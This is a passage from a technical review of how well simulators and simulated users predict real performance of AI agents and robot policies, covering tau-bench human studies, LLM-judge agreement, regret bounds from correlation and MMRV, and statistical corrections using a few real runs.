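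Two simulators can agree with each other and still be wrong about reality, as happened in the robot study. Under changes in lighting and image quality, the policy rankings from REALM and VLA-Arena have a Spearman correlation of 0.70, but VLA-Arena's ranking has zero correlation with the real one. Without the real runs, the 0.70 would have looked like evidence that both simulators were accurate.

### Simulated customers and people in four countries

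τ-bench is a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an online shop or an airline. The agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state and its messages contain the required information.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the simulated customer. A GPT-4o agent attempted all 115 shop tasks three times with each of four customer models. It passed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference of nearly 9 points between the lowest and highest is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not just chance.

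They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers, with about 40 participants in most groups. Each person completed 4 of 18 tasks. To choose the 18, Seshadri and colleagues had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of passes, from zero to five. This selection fixed the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%.

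With participants in the United States, the agent's success rate was 45.2%, only about 5 points lower than with simulated customers. But within the difficulty levels, the simulated and human success rates differed by 15.1 points on average, and the simulator underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With people, the agent passed 30.8% on tasks it had never passed with simulated customers and 39.0% on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in all four countries, the simulator also overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

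Part of this pattern would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulator. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty, so some tasks with no passes failed by chance and would do better on new runs. If the tasks' true pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those that failed all five times would pass about 14% of new simulated runs. Chance could therefore explain nearly half of the 30.8%. It would explain little of the gap at 60%, where new runs would pass about 57% of the time. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could change either result a lot.

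The agent's success also depended on who the customer was. It passed 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap between these groups was 19 points. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A simulated rate of 50% is within a point of the real rate for the White speakers but more than 10 points too high for the Black speakers, so no single simulated customer could match both groups.

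Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to find the cause. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24.5% of the failures with people. They attributed 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of those with people to the customer alone, for instance because of a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. Developers who worked only from simulated failures would therefore spend too little effort on helping the agent deal with unclear requests. However, the participants were acting out written instructions, and may have made some mistakes that a customer with a real problem would not.

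### 31 simulators compared with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested many more simulators. They used all 165 shop and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Each of 31 language models played the customer once in every task, and so did each of three separate groups of people (451 people in total).

The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people as users. With most general-purpose language models as simulated users, it passed more, up to 77.8%. It passed fewer with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

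Zhou and colleagues attribute the high success rates to how the simulated customers behave. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite phrases such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. In one shop task, a participant typed a name and postcode, had to try again after an error, and took eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished the same task in three turns. These differences make the explanation plausible, but the researchers did not vary one behaviour at a time to see which raises the agent's success.

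A simple attempt to make the simulated customer more realistic did not work. On 50 tasks, instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration brought its politeness closer to that of people but made it too uncertain. The average gap between simulated and human success rates, calculated within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the gap for some of the groups the simulator had matched worst.

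By the same measure, on the full set of tasks, several simulators matched people's results by difficulty almost as well as other people did. Among the best simulators, GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 points and GPT-5 by 10.2, while two groups of participants differed from each other by 8.1. Some of each gap is due to chance, because each group provided only one conversation per task.

Zhou and colleagues also combined six measures of behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest among the simulators, at 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people. The index can be misleading for a team interested in success rates. GPT-5.1 had one of the better scores, 73.5, but its gap in success rates was 17.2 points, while GPT-4o scored 71.2 with a gap just over half as large.

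### Ratings by people and by language models

After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the quality of the interaction higher than people did. Its ratings were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for the agent's resemblance to a human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

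People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses much of what matters to users. It could also mean that users often cannot tell whether the agent did its job, since a customer in a chat cannot see which card the refund went to.

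Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) favour the second reading in *GAUGE*. They tested customer-service agents on the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer. Three people who did not know the outcomes rated 150 of the conversations. Of the 40 conversations rated satisfactory, 23 (57.5%) had failed the automatic check. The failure rate over all 150 was 57.3%, so a satisfactory rating did not predict success. With only 40 such conversations, the 95% interval for the 57.5% is roughly 42% to 72%, but the correlation between ratings and success over all 150 was slightly negative (−0.147).

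A polite agent can satisfy people without completing any tasks. In one test, Bodhwani and colleagues limited an agent to so few steps that it never completed a task. People still rated their satisfaction with its conversations at 4.6 out of 7 on average, higher than for most of the working versions.

A language model judge that read the agent's tool calls as well as its messages did better. Its instructions emphasised company policy and whether the agent had solved the problem. The automatic check failed 40.2% of the full set of conversations, but only 20.0% of those the judge approved.

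Neither study shows whether users or the automatic check are more often right. An agent may solve a problem in a way the check marks as a failure, and some τ-bench tasks are known to have faulty checks. Someone would have to examine the disputed conversations one by one to find out. Until then, a team should report satisfaction and task success separately.

### Changing the simulated customer in GAUGE

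Bodhwani and colleagues repeated part of their work with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer. The first repeat used 12 versions of one agent, some of them deliberately impaired, with 216 conversations per simulator:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as customer | GPT-5.4 as customer |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations that failed | 68% | 79% |
| Failures among those the judge approved | 43.6% | 66.7% |
| Failures among those with high simulated satisfaction | 52.9% | 69.8% |

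With both customers, many conversations that the judge approved had failed. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the gap between satisfaction and success does not depend on one simulator. The size of the gap does change, though. The failure rate was lower among approved conversations by 24 points with the first customer but by only 12 with the second, so a team could not assume that the judge's error rate with one customer would hold for the other.

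The customer's personality mattered even more. Replacing τ²-bench's default customer with six personalities, such as impatient, anxious and sceptical, lowered the average success rate of the 12 versions from 47% to 27%. The success rate was 38% with both anxious and sceptical customers, but their simulated satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7.

The second repeat ranked 25 agents, made up of 14 models from six companies, most of them at two temperature settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the order of the agents by the judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with their order by task success. With GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.93. Each figure compares the judge with the automatic check inside a single simulator, so the two figures don't show whether both customers ranked the agents alike. If an agent did worse with GPT-5.4 as the customer, both its success rate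 and its judge scores would fall, and the correlation could stay high while the agent dropped several places. The repeat does show that the judge could still rank agents by success within a simulator after the customer model changed.

The judge was weak at ranking agents of similar strength. With the original customer, 87 pairs of agents had success rates that differed by less than 10 points, and the judge preferred the less successful agent in 27 of them (31%). It did so in under 1% of the 211 pairs with larger gaps. The problem remained with GPT-5.4 as the customer, and the correlation among the 11 strongest agents was 0.51.

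### Which conclusions survived

Success rates changed with the simulator. The average in OccuBench ranged from 29.3% to 67.9%. In τ-bench, a single agent's success rate changed by 9 points depending on the simulated customer, and differed by up to 14 points between people and simulators. A release rule such as "at least 70% in simulation" therefore means little unless it specifies the simulator, including its language model and instructions.

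The order of two agents was much more stable when their scores were far apart. In OccuBench, seven pairs of agents were more than 10.2 points apart in the Gemini simulator, and all seven kept their order in both other simulators. The largest gap that reversed was the 10.2 points between Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7. This threshold comes from one set of agents and could be different elsewhere.

Explanations of failure changed as easily as success rates. The policies' main weakness was unfamiliar objects in REALM but object positions in VLA-Arena. When people replaced simulated customers, most of the blame for failures shifted from the agent to the customer. A team should confirm such a diagnosis in the real environment before spending months on a fix.

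The τ-bench studies don't show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people. The ranking could change if simulated customers mainly helped agents that handle unclear requests badly. Checking this requires results from real users for several agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) has these, with six simulators, nine agents and about 1,000 real sessions per agent. But it compares the agents by user satisfaction, which in GAUGE was unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task.

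## How much a choice based on the simulator can lose

A team that uses a simulator to choose an agent may pick one that does worse in the real environment than another candidate. Regret measures this loss as the real success rate of the best candidate minus that of the chosen agent. If the best candidate passes 80% of the real tasks and the chosen agent passes 73%, the regret is 7 percentage points.

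Papers on simulators usually report a correlation or MMRV instead of regret, and neither directly measures how much a wrong choice would lose. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, converts these statistics into regret by calculating the largest possible loss from using any simulator with a given value or a better one. If this worst-case loss is small, the statistic alone is enough to show that the choice is nearly as good as the best one. If it is large, the actual loss may still be small, but the statistic isn't enough to show that.

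### Three decisions

The loss depends on what the team is deciding. Viola distinguishes routing, where a team can use a different agent for each task and needs the best one for each, from deployment, where a team needs one agent for everything and chooses the one with the highest average. A team can also use the simulator to draw up a shortlist, test those agents in the real environment and choose the best of them. It loses nothing if the shortlist includes the best agent and the real tests are accurate.

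Viola uses an example with three agents and three tasks to show that a simulator can be good for one decision and bad for another. The success rates below (in percent) are invented, but they reproduce the losses in Viola's example and the correlation of 0.954 that two of its simulators share.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | A 30, B 10, C 0 | A 30, B 80, C 60 | A 70, B 0, C 90 | A 43, B 30, C 50 |
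| One-error simulator | A 40, B 10, C 0 | A 30, B 60, C 80 | A 70, B 0, C 90 | A 47, B 23, C 57 |
| Three-error simulator | A 18, B 22, C 0 | A 30, B 68, C 72 | A 82, B 0, C 78 | A 43, B 30, C 50 |
| Well-ordered simulator | A 6, B 2, C 0 | A 30, B 80, C 60 | A 14, B 0, C 18 | A 17, B 27, C 26 |

The next table gives the Pearson correlation over all nine combinations of agent and task, MMRV averaged over the tasks, and the losses in percentage points.

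| | Correlation | MMRV | Loss per task, best agent for each | Loss, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-error simulator | 0.954 | 0.044 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Three-error simulator | 0.954 | 0.133 | 20 | 0 |
| Well-ordered simulator | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The one-error simulator ranks C first on task 2, where B is 20 points better in the real environment. It ranks the best agent first on the other two tasks, so choosing by it loses an average of 6.7 points per task. Choosing by the three-error simulator loses 20 points on every task. Using C for every task would lose an average of 16.7 points, so a team choosing an agent for each task would do better to ignore this simulator, despite its correlation of 0.954.

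The well-ordered simulator ranks the agents correctly on every task, but its scores on tasks 1 and 3 are only a fifth of the real rates. Its averages therefore depend mostly on task 2, and B, the worst agent overall, comes first.

### Why a high correlation allows many small mistakes

A correlation of r leaves a share 1 − r² of the variation in the real success rates unexplained. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the real rates and their overall average. After the best linear rescaling of the simulated scores, their squared errors add up to

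S × (1 − r²)

This total limits how much wrong choices can lose. Suppose the best agent on a task beats another by a gap g. If the simulator scores both agents at the midpoint between their real scores, they tie, and the team can pick the worse one and lose all of g. Each score is off by g ÷ 2, so the squared error is 2 × (g ÷ 2)², or g² ÷ 2.

Small mistakes therefore use little of the budget. A 20-point mistake uses 0.02 and a 10-point mistake uses 0.005, so four 10-point mistakes use as much as one 20-point mistake but lose twice as many points in total. In the example, S is 0.97 and a correlation of 0.954 leaves a budget of about 0.087, which is more than the 0.06 needed for three 20-point mistakes.

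The budget also grows with the number of agents. With K agents and T tasks, S is at most KT ÷ 4, because success rates lie between 0 and 1. A mistake of g on every task costs at least T × g² ÷ 2. This has to fit into a budget of at most KT(1 − r²) ÷ 4, which gives

g ≤ √(K(1 − r²) ÷ 2)

For three agents and a correlation of 0.954, the formula gives 37 points, and Viola's more exact version gives 31.

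With enough agents, the limit reaches 100 points and the correlation guarantees nothing. Viola proves that this happens for K agents unless 1 − r² is below 2.92 ÷ K. With 15 or more agents, for example, a simulator could score most of them accurately, have a correlation of 0.9, and still give its highest score to an agent that nearly always fails when another nearly always succeeds.

### Why MMRV gives a tighter limit

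MMRV measures mistakes in the same unit as the loss. Suppose the agent chosen using the simulator is worse than the best agent by g on a task. The simulator has put these two agents in the wrong order or tied them, so the largest violation for at least one of them is g or more. MMRV averages over K agents, so the task's MMRV is at least g ÷ K. If the average MMRV across tasks is v, the average loss per task is at most Kv.

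If the simulator has a single top-scoring agent on every task, each mistake counts twice, once for the best agent and once for the agent wrongly chosen, so the limit is Kv ÷ 2. In the example, the limit is 6.7 points for the one-error simulator and 20 points for the three-error simulator, which equals the actual loss in each case.

The table compares the limits for choosing an agent for each task. The correlations cover all combinations of agent and task, while the share of correctly ordered pairs compares only agents on the same task.

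| Statistic | Largest loss per task with K agents | Value that guarantees at most 5 points with five agents |
|---|---|---|
| MMRV (v) | Kv, or Kv ÷ 2 with a single top agent on every task | 0.02 or less, with a single top agent |
| Pearson (r) | at most √(K(1 − r²) ÷ 2) | 0.9995 |
| Kendall (τ) | K × √((1 − τ) ÷ 2) | 0.9998 |
| Spearman (ρ) | K × ∛((1 − ρ) ÷ 4) | 0.999996 |
| Share of pairs ordered correctly (A) | (1 − A) × K(K − 1) ÷ 2 | 99.5% |

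No robot study could measure a correlation precisely enough to show that it is 0.9995. An MMRV of 0.02 is also hard to achieve, but some simulators reach it.

### Why order within tasks is not enough to choose one agent

Multiplying all of a simulator's scores on one task by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the agents on that task, the correlation within it, or MMRV. But it changes the task's weight in the averages, so a different agent can come first overall. The well-ordered simulator is an example, since its scores are the real success rates with those on tasks 1 and 3 divided by five. Viola proves that no statistic based only on comparisons within tasks can certify, from its value alone, which single agent to deploy.

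Ranking the agents perfectly on each task does rule out some choices. If one agent beats another on every task, the weaker one can't have the higher simulated average. A choice can therefore lose at most the gap between the best real average and the lowest real average among agents that no single rival beats on every task. For WorldGym, a learned video model tested with three robot policies on 17 tasks, this gap is 52 points. WorldGym's correlation with real results over all combinations of policy and task is only 0.785. But because this correlation also reflects differences between tasks, it and the published real results together rule out any loss from deploying one policy.

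MMRV gives an upper bound on the loss from deploying one agent if researchers calculate it from each agent's overall success rate, because those rates can then be treated as results on a single task. In TextWorld, for example, Word2World's MMRV of 0.046 for five agents means the loss can be at most 5 × 0.046, or 23 percentage points. A team that picked the weakest of the three agents tied for first in Word2World would lose 13 points. For the BehR model, the bound is 3 points, and a team would lose that much by picking the weaker of the two agents tied for first.

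### What published robot studies guarantee

Viola collected 52 comparisons from eleven papers that test ways of evaluating robot policies, with two to eight policies in each comparison. The papers report 51 Pearson correlations, and none of them rules out a loss of five points or more per task. Even the highest, 0.995 for five policies on one task, is compatible with a loss of 14.4 points, and thirteen set no limit on the loss. MMRV does somewhat better. It limits the loss to at most five points in 7 of the 48 comparisons that report it, or in 14 if the evaluator had a single top policy on every task.

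These limits are wide even for some simulators with high correlations. A range in the third column means Viola's proof does not give the exact worst case. The last column gives the general limit from MMRV, then the limit when there is a single top policy.

| Simulator and policies | Correlation | Loss the correlation leaves open | Loss MMRV leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld, 8 policies | 0.989 | 26–28 points | not reported |
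| SIMPLER, picking up a can, 6 policies | 0.976 | 32–35 points | 19 or 9 points |
| Veo, ordinary scenes, 8 policies | 0.88 | 70–94 points | 24 or 12 points |

The two limits can be far apart, as they are in *DREAM* (2026), a study outside Viola's collection. It reconstructs a robot's workspace in simulation and compares three policies on two tasks. The correlations are 0.98 and 0.99, which by Viola's formula allow losses of up to about 21 and 16 points. MMRV is zero on both tasks, so choosing by simulator results loses nothing for these policies and the measured success rates.

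Some studies still report agreement as correlations. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests video models on WorldGym's tasks and gives correlations over all 51 combinations of policy and task, and over the 17 tasks for each policy. The per-policy correlations cannot show which policy is best. Adding 30 percentage points to all of one policy's simulated rates would leave its correlation unchanged but could move that policy from last place to first.

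Viola also examined which statistics go with smaller losses in practice. This requires many evaluators of the same agents, which robotics lacks, so Viola used 702 comparisons between automatic translation metrics and human ratings. A good MMRV went with a small loss more consistently than a good correlation did (median Kendall correlations of 0.52 and 0.32). The share of correctly ordered pairs did at least as well as MMRV, at 0.56. But for methods that predict which neural-network designs will work, MMRV did worse than the correlation (−0.04 compared with 0.35).

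### When one fixed agent would have been better

When researchers publish outcome tables for both the simulator and the real environment, we can calculate how much was lost by basing choices on the simulator. Viola found eleven such comparisons, eight of them in robotics. The table shows four, with losses in percentage points. "One fixed policy" means using the policy with the best real average on every task.

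| Simulator | Correlation | Loss per task, simulator's choices | Loss per task, one fixed policy | Loss, simulator's choice of one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | 0.785 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| SIMPLER, visual matching | 0.941 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 0 |
| SIMPLER, variant aggregation | 0.834 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| SIMPLER, on AutoEval's tasks | 0.450 | 41.5 | 25.5 | 0 |

The two versions of SIMPLER in the middle rows use the same policies and real results. Visual matching puts photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects and adjusts their textures. Variant aggregation averages the results over scenes with altered backgrounds, lighting and textures. With variant aggregation, choosing a policy for each task lost twice as much as using one good policy throughout. (A team without real results would not have known which policy that was.)

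The last row uses real tests from *AutoEval* (2025), a system that runs and scores robot trials with little human help. One policy, Open-π0, did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink but often succeeded on the real robot. *AutoEval* concludes that SIMPLER's usefulness depends on the policy. The policy that scored best in SIMPLER was still the best of the six in the real tests. But if only two of the six had been candidates, choosing by SIMPLER scores could, in the worst case, have meant picking a policy that was 36 points worse.

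SIMPLER's developers present it as a tool to help choose between checkpoints, which are saved versions of a policy. On their project page, Li and colleagues write that SIMPLER can "perform checkpoint selection", citing its low MMRV and high correlation. The page for its software, *SimplerEnv*, describes the simulated results as "valuable quantitative metrics for checkpoint selection". Li and colleagues are more cautious in the original paper, where they stress that they aim to give developers a readily available signal while improving a policy, not to replace real tests completely.

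Viola objects that none of these sources states how much a choice based on the simulator could lose. The simulator may still be the best guide available before a real test. A common alternative is to measure how closely a policy's actions match recorded human demonstrations. In Li and colleagues' comparison of six checkpoints, that method had a worse average MMRV (0.375) than SIMPLER with either visual matching (0.056) or variant aggregation (0.143). SIMPLER's developers recommend visual matching as the default.

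### The limit set by the number of real runs

All these calculations treat the published real success rates as exact, although some come from few runs. WorldGym's real results come from 10 runs per policy and task, SIMPLER's from 24 to 75, and AutoEval's from 50. Viola calculated how much a choice could lose even with a perfect simulator if each true rate could lie anywhere in its 95% confidence interval. The safest choice could still lose up to 21 points for WorldGym, 14 and 22 for SIMPLER's two robots, and 8 for AutoEval. A better simulator would not reduce these losses, because the uncertainty is in the real results.

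The simulator's own runs add uncertainty. In the published results, AutoEval's automatic scorer chose the best policy on every task. Allowing for chance in both sets of 50 runs, Viola can guarantee only that the scorer's choices lose at most 30 points per task. Lowering that limit to five points would take about 1,000 runs per policy and task in each set, if the success rates stayed the same.

The real results can still help in choosing a policy, even when they cannot guarantee a good choice. Viola also took the published rates as true and calculated how often new tests of the same size would lead to a good choice. Depending on the study, choosing the observed winner on each task would have a 91% to over 99% probability of losing at most five points on average.

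### Why actual losses are usually smaller

The worst case assumes that the simulator's errors fall where they do the most damage, which random errors rarely do. Random errors of typical size σ mostly confuse agents that are within about σ of each other, so a mistake usually loses no more than about σ. Agents that close together also become rarer as σ shrinks. The expected loss therefore falls at least as fast as σ², while the limit from the correlation falls only in proportion to σ.

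Viola simulated random errors on nine published outcome tables. The limit on the loss calculated from the correlation was 31 times the average loss with errors of 8 points and 180 times with errors of 1 point, so it overstated the loss more when the simulator was more accurate. The limit calculated from MMRV was 4.6 and 6.5 times the average loss, respectively.

Real simulators probably do worse than this model suggests, because their errors often depend on the agent or the task. Extra simulated runs would not remove such errors, which include those on Open-π0. There is still good reason to trust a reasonably accurate simulator when the differences between agents are large. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested policies on four tasks, with 20 starting positions per task, in a learned simulator and on a real robot. It found strong correlations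 between the simulated and real results, and concludes that a policy with a substantial lead in the simulator is likely to be ahead in reality too.

Decisions that depend only on averages are also easier to get right. Given the published real results, the correlation guarantees a loss of at most five points in two of the eleven comparisons when one agent is deployed, and in six when two are shortlisted. It guarantees this in none of the comparisons when an agent is chosen for each task. A shortlist of two contained the best policy in all eight robot comparisons, including the one in which SIMPLER's first choice was 8.7 points worse. However, four of the eight involved only three policies, which makes this result less impressive.

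A shortlist can save many real runs, but a strict guarantee remains expensive. To find an agent within ε of the best of k agents, with a probability of error of at most δ, Viola's method needs

runs per agent = ln((k − 1) ÷ δ) ÷ ε²

For six agents, a tolerance of five points and a 5% chance of error, this takes about 1,840 runs per agent, or 11,000 in total. For four agents, it takes about 1,640 each, or 6,550 in total, which is the 41% reduction that Viola reports for SIMPLER with visual matching. Across the robot comparisons, the reduction ranges from 0% to 100%, assuming the published success rates used to choose the shortlist are exact. Since SIMPLER's original study used only about 1,500 real and simulated test pairs in total, most teams would have to accept a larger tolerance or a higher chance of error.

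### What a study should publish

Viola proposes a "validation card" listing what readers need to work out the possible loss for their own decision:

1. The real and simulated outcome tables, the number of runs behind each success rate, and the actual loss for each decision.

2. If the tables are not available, MMRV with the number of agents, whether the simulator had a single top agent on every task, and each agent's real and simulated average. The study should also give the largest real gap between two agents that the simulator orders wrongly or ties, both for the overall averages and as an average over tasks. A correlation should never appear alone, and the study should state whether it covers all tasks together or each task separately.

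3. The decision that the simulator is meant to support, and the agents and tasks that the results cover.

The largest wrongly ordered gap is useful to a team that has only some of the agents. Using SIMPLER with visual matching to choose among all six policies lost 1.7 points per task, but using it to choose between the least favourable pair on each task would have lost 14.2 points. The averages across tasks are needed because MMRV within tasks cannot show which single agent to deploy.

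Researchers already have the results, so they could supply most of this with little extra work. Of the 52 robot comparisons, 48 report MMRV, but none of Viola's sources fully states which decision its simulator is for.

### New agents and new tasks

Teams usually want to test an agent that did not exist when researchers checked the simulator. Suppose the new agent and the K agents already tested are a random sample from the same population. Viola shows that if K is less than 19, any 95% guarantee covering the new agent is uninformative for at least one possible set of results.

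The proof uses a hypothetical agent that always fails in reality but gets the highest score in the simulator. If this agent is one of K + 1 agents in random order, and K of them are tested, it has a 1 ÷ (K + 1) chance of being the untested one. With fewer than 19 tested agents, this chance is above 5%, so any 95% guarantee has to cover this case. None of the robot comparisons had more than eight policies.

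New tasks are a more manageable problem if they come from the same population as the old ones. Let B be the largest average loss that the published results allow, and ε the loss that the team will accept. The number of tasks needed for a guarantee with 95% confidence is

T ≥ 2ε × ln(20) ÷ (ε − B)²

For a tolerance of five points, this is 120 tasks if B is zero and 333 if B is two points. The robot studies with full tables had at most 17 tasks. Their developers also selected the tasks deliberately, so even a much larger set selected the same way would not satisfy the assumption of random sampling.

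Translation data suggest that new agents cause less trouble than the worst case allows. Viola left out one translation system at a time, calculated the limit on the loss from the others, and then used the metric to choose among all of them. The limits from the correlation and from MMRV each held in about 99% of 10,599 cases. They held less often when applied to the following year, because both the systems and the texts were different. The limit from MMRV then held in only 39 of 55 cases, while the looser limit from the correlation held in 53.

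## Correcting simulated results with a few real runs

A few dozen real runs give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate, but they also show how far off the simulator's results are and in which direction. A team can then correct the simulated success rate instead of discarding it. How well the correction works depends mainly on whether the real runs come from the agent being scored or from other agents.

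### Inverting the error rates

A team that knows what share of an agent's real passes (s) and real failures (f) the simulator passes can work back from the simulated success rate q to the real rate p:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, and the algebra is the same for a simulator.

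The correction can fail badly if s and f come from a different agent. For Qwen3-1.7B in Huang and colleagues' TextWorld results, Word2World has an f of 0.3575 and an s of 0.857. Applying these two values to three agents gives:

| Agent | Simulated rate | Corrected rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.5% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 129% | 87% |

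The first row is correct by construction because the error rates come from the same games. For Qwen3-0.6B, the true f was 0.425, and the correction removed too little. Word2World passed Qwen3-8B on every game, so the true s and f are both 1, the formula would divide by zero, and no other correction could recover the agent's real success rate from those results.

The estimate of s is also based on only seven real wins. The corrected rate for Qwen3-8B would be 100% if Word2World had passed one more of them, and 180% if it had passed one fewer.

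Dividing by s − f magnifies random errors too. If s − f is 0.5, an error of 2 points in the simulated rate becomes 4 points in the corrected one, and if s − f is 0.2, it becomes 10. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this can turn a comparison upside down. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and a third model graded them. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points better:

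| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the incorrect result worse, because the judge separated right from wrong answers much better for Qwen (s − f of 0.38) than for Gemma (0.09). Measuring the rates separately removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and treating a clear difference between models as a warning against shared error rates.

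### How many real failures an error rate needs

To estimate f within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

1.96² × f × (1 − f) ÷ 0.05²

real failures. This is 139 failures if f is 10%, 246 if it is 20%, and 385 if it is 50%. An agent that passes half its real tasks would have to attempt about 770 to fail 385 of them. The same formula with s in place of f gives the number of real passes.

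With those numbers, the method has little use for a single agent, because the 770 real runs would measure the agent's success rate directly, to within about 3.5 points, without a simulator. Inverting the error rates saves real runs only if a team can reuse the same s and f for many agents, and the TextWorld and biology examples show that such reuse is risky.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. It needs no separate error rates. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use it in a system called SureSim. They run a policy many times in simulation and a few times in both settings, then calculate

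estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

In the first experiment, a robot policy averaged 0.174 over the extra simulated runs. On the paired runs, it averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation. Adding the difference of 0.058 to 0.174 gives an estimate of 0.232 for the policy's real average. A lenient or strict simulator doesn't bias this estimate as long as the paired tasks are a random sample of the tasks the team cares about.

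The correction must also be measured on the agent it is applied to. Word2World overstated Qwen3-1.7B's success rate by 34 points. Subtracting 34 points from Qwen3-8B's simulated rate of 100% would give 66%, but its real rate was 87%.

### Why the gain depends on correlation

The estimate is useful only if it is more precise than the average of the real runs alone. Suppose that there are n paired runs, and so many simulated runs that their average is practically exact. The remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences. If real scores have standard deviation σ_R, simulated scores have standard deviation σ_S, and the two have correlation ρ across tasks, the variance of the estimate is

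(σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S) ÷ n

An estimate from the real runs alone has variance σ_R² ÷ n. The simulator therefore helps only when ρ is greater than σ_S ÷ (2σ_R), which is 0.5 if real and simulated scores vary equally. When ρ is lower than this, adding the simulated results increases the variance.

For passes and failures, each paired difference is −1 for a false pass, +1 for a false fail and 0 when the verdicts agree. If false passes and false fails are about equally common, the variance of the differences is the share of wrong verdicts. The variance of the real results is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's real pass rate. This is highest, at 0.25, when the agent passes half its tasks, so even then the simulator has to be right more than 75% of the time to be of any use in this correction.

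A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the simulated scores by a weight. With the best weight, the variance is (1 − ρ²)σ_R² ÷ n, so a correlation of ρ = 0.5 reduces the number of real runs needed by 25%, and ρ = 0.7 reduces it by about half. The table shows the real runs each version would need as a percentage of the number needed without a simulator. The figures are calculated from published results and assume unlimited simulated runs.

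| Simulator and agent | Agreement | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWR-72B, software patches | 77% | 93% | 71% |
| BehR model, Qwen3-32B on WebShop | 84% | 116% | 84% |
| Word2World, Qwen3-1.7B in TextWorld | 65% | 694% | 96% |

The BehR model's results match the real environment more often than SWR-72B's do, but using it saves fewer real runs. Qwen3-32B fails most WebShop tasks, so its real results vary little and a small sample of real runs measures them fairly well.

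The team has to estimate the best weight from the same few paired runs, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed scores, PPI++ beats real runs alone only if the correlation exceeds a minimum that depends on the number of paired runs. With zero correlation, PPI++ is always worse. The added error is limited because the weight shrinks towards zero as the simulator becomes less informative, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes more erratic. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too large.

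### SureSim's experiments

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulated runs, they used up to 2,100 other object models from a public collection. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between.

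Each test used 60 paired results. The researchers repeated the calculation on 100 random samples of their data and counted how many more real results they would have needed to get an equally narrow 90% confidence interval without the simulator.

| Policy | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
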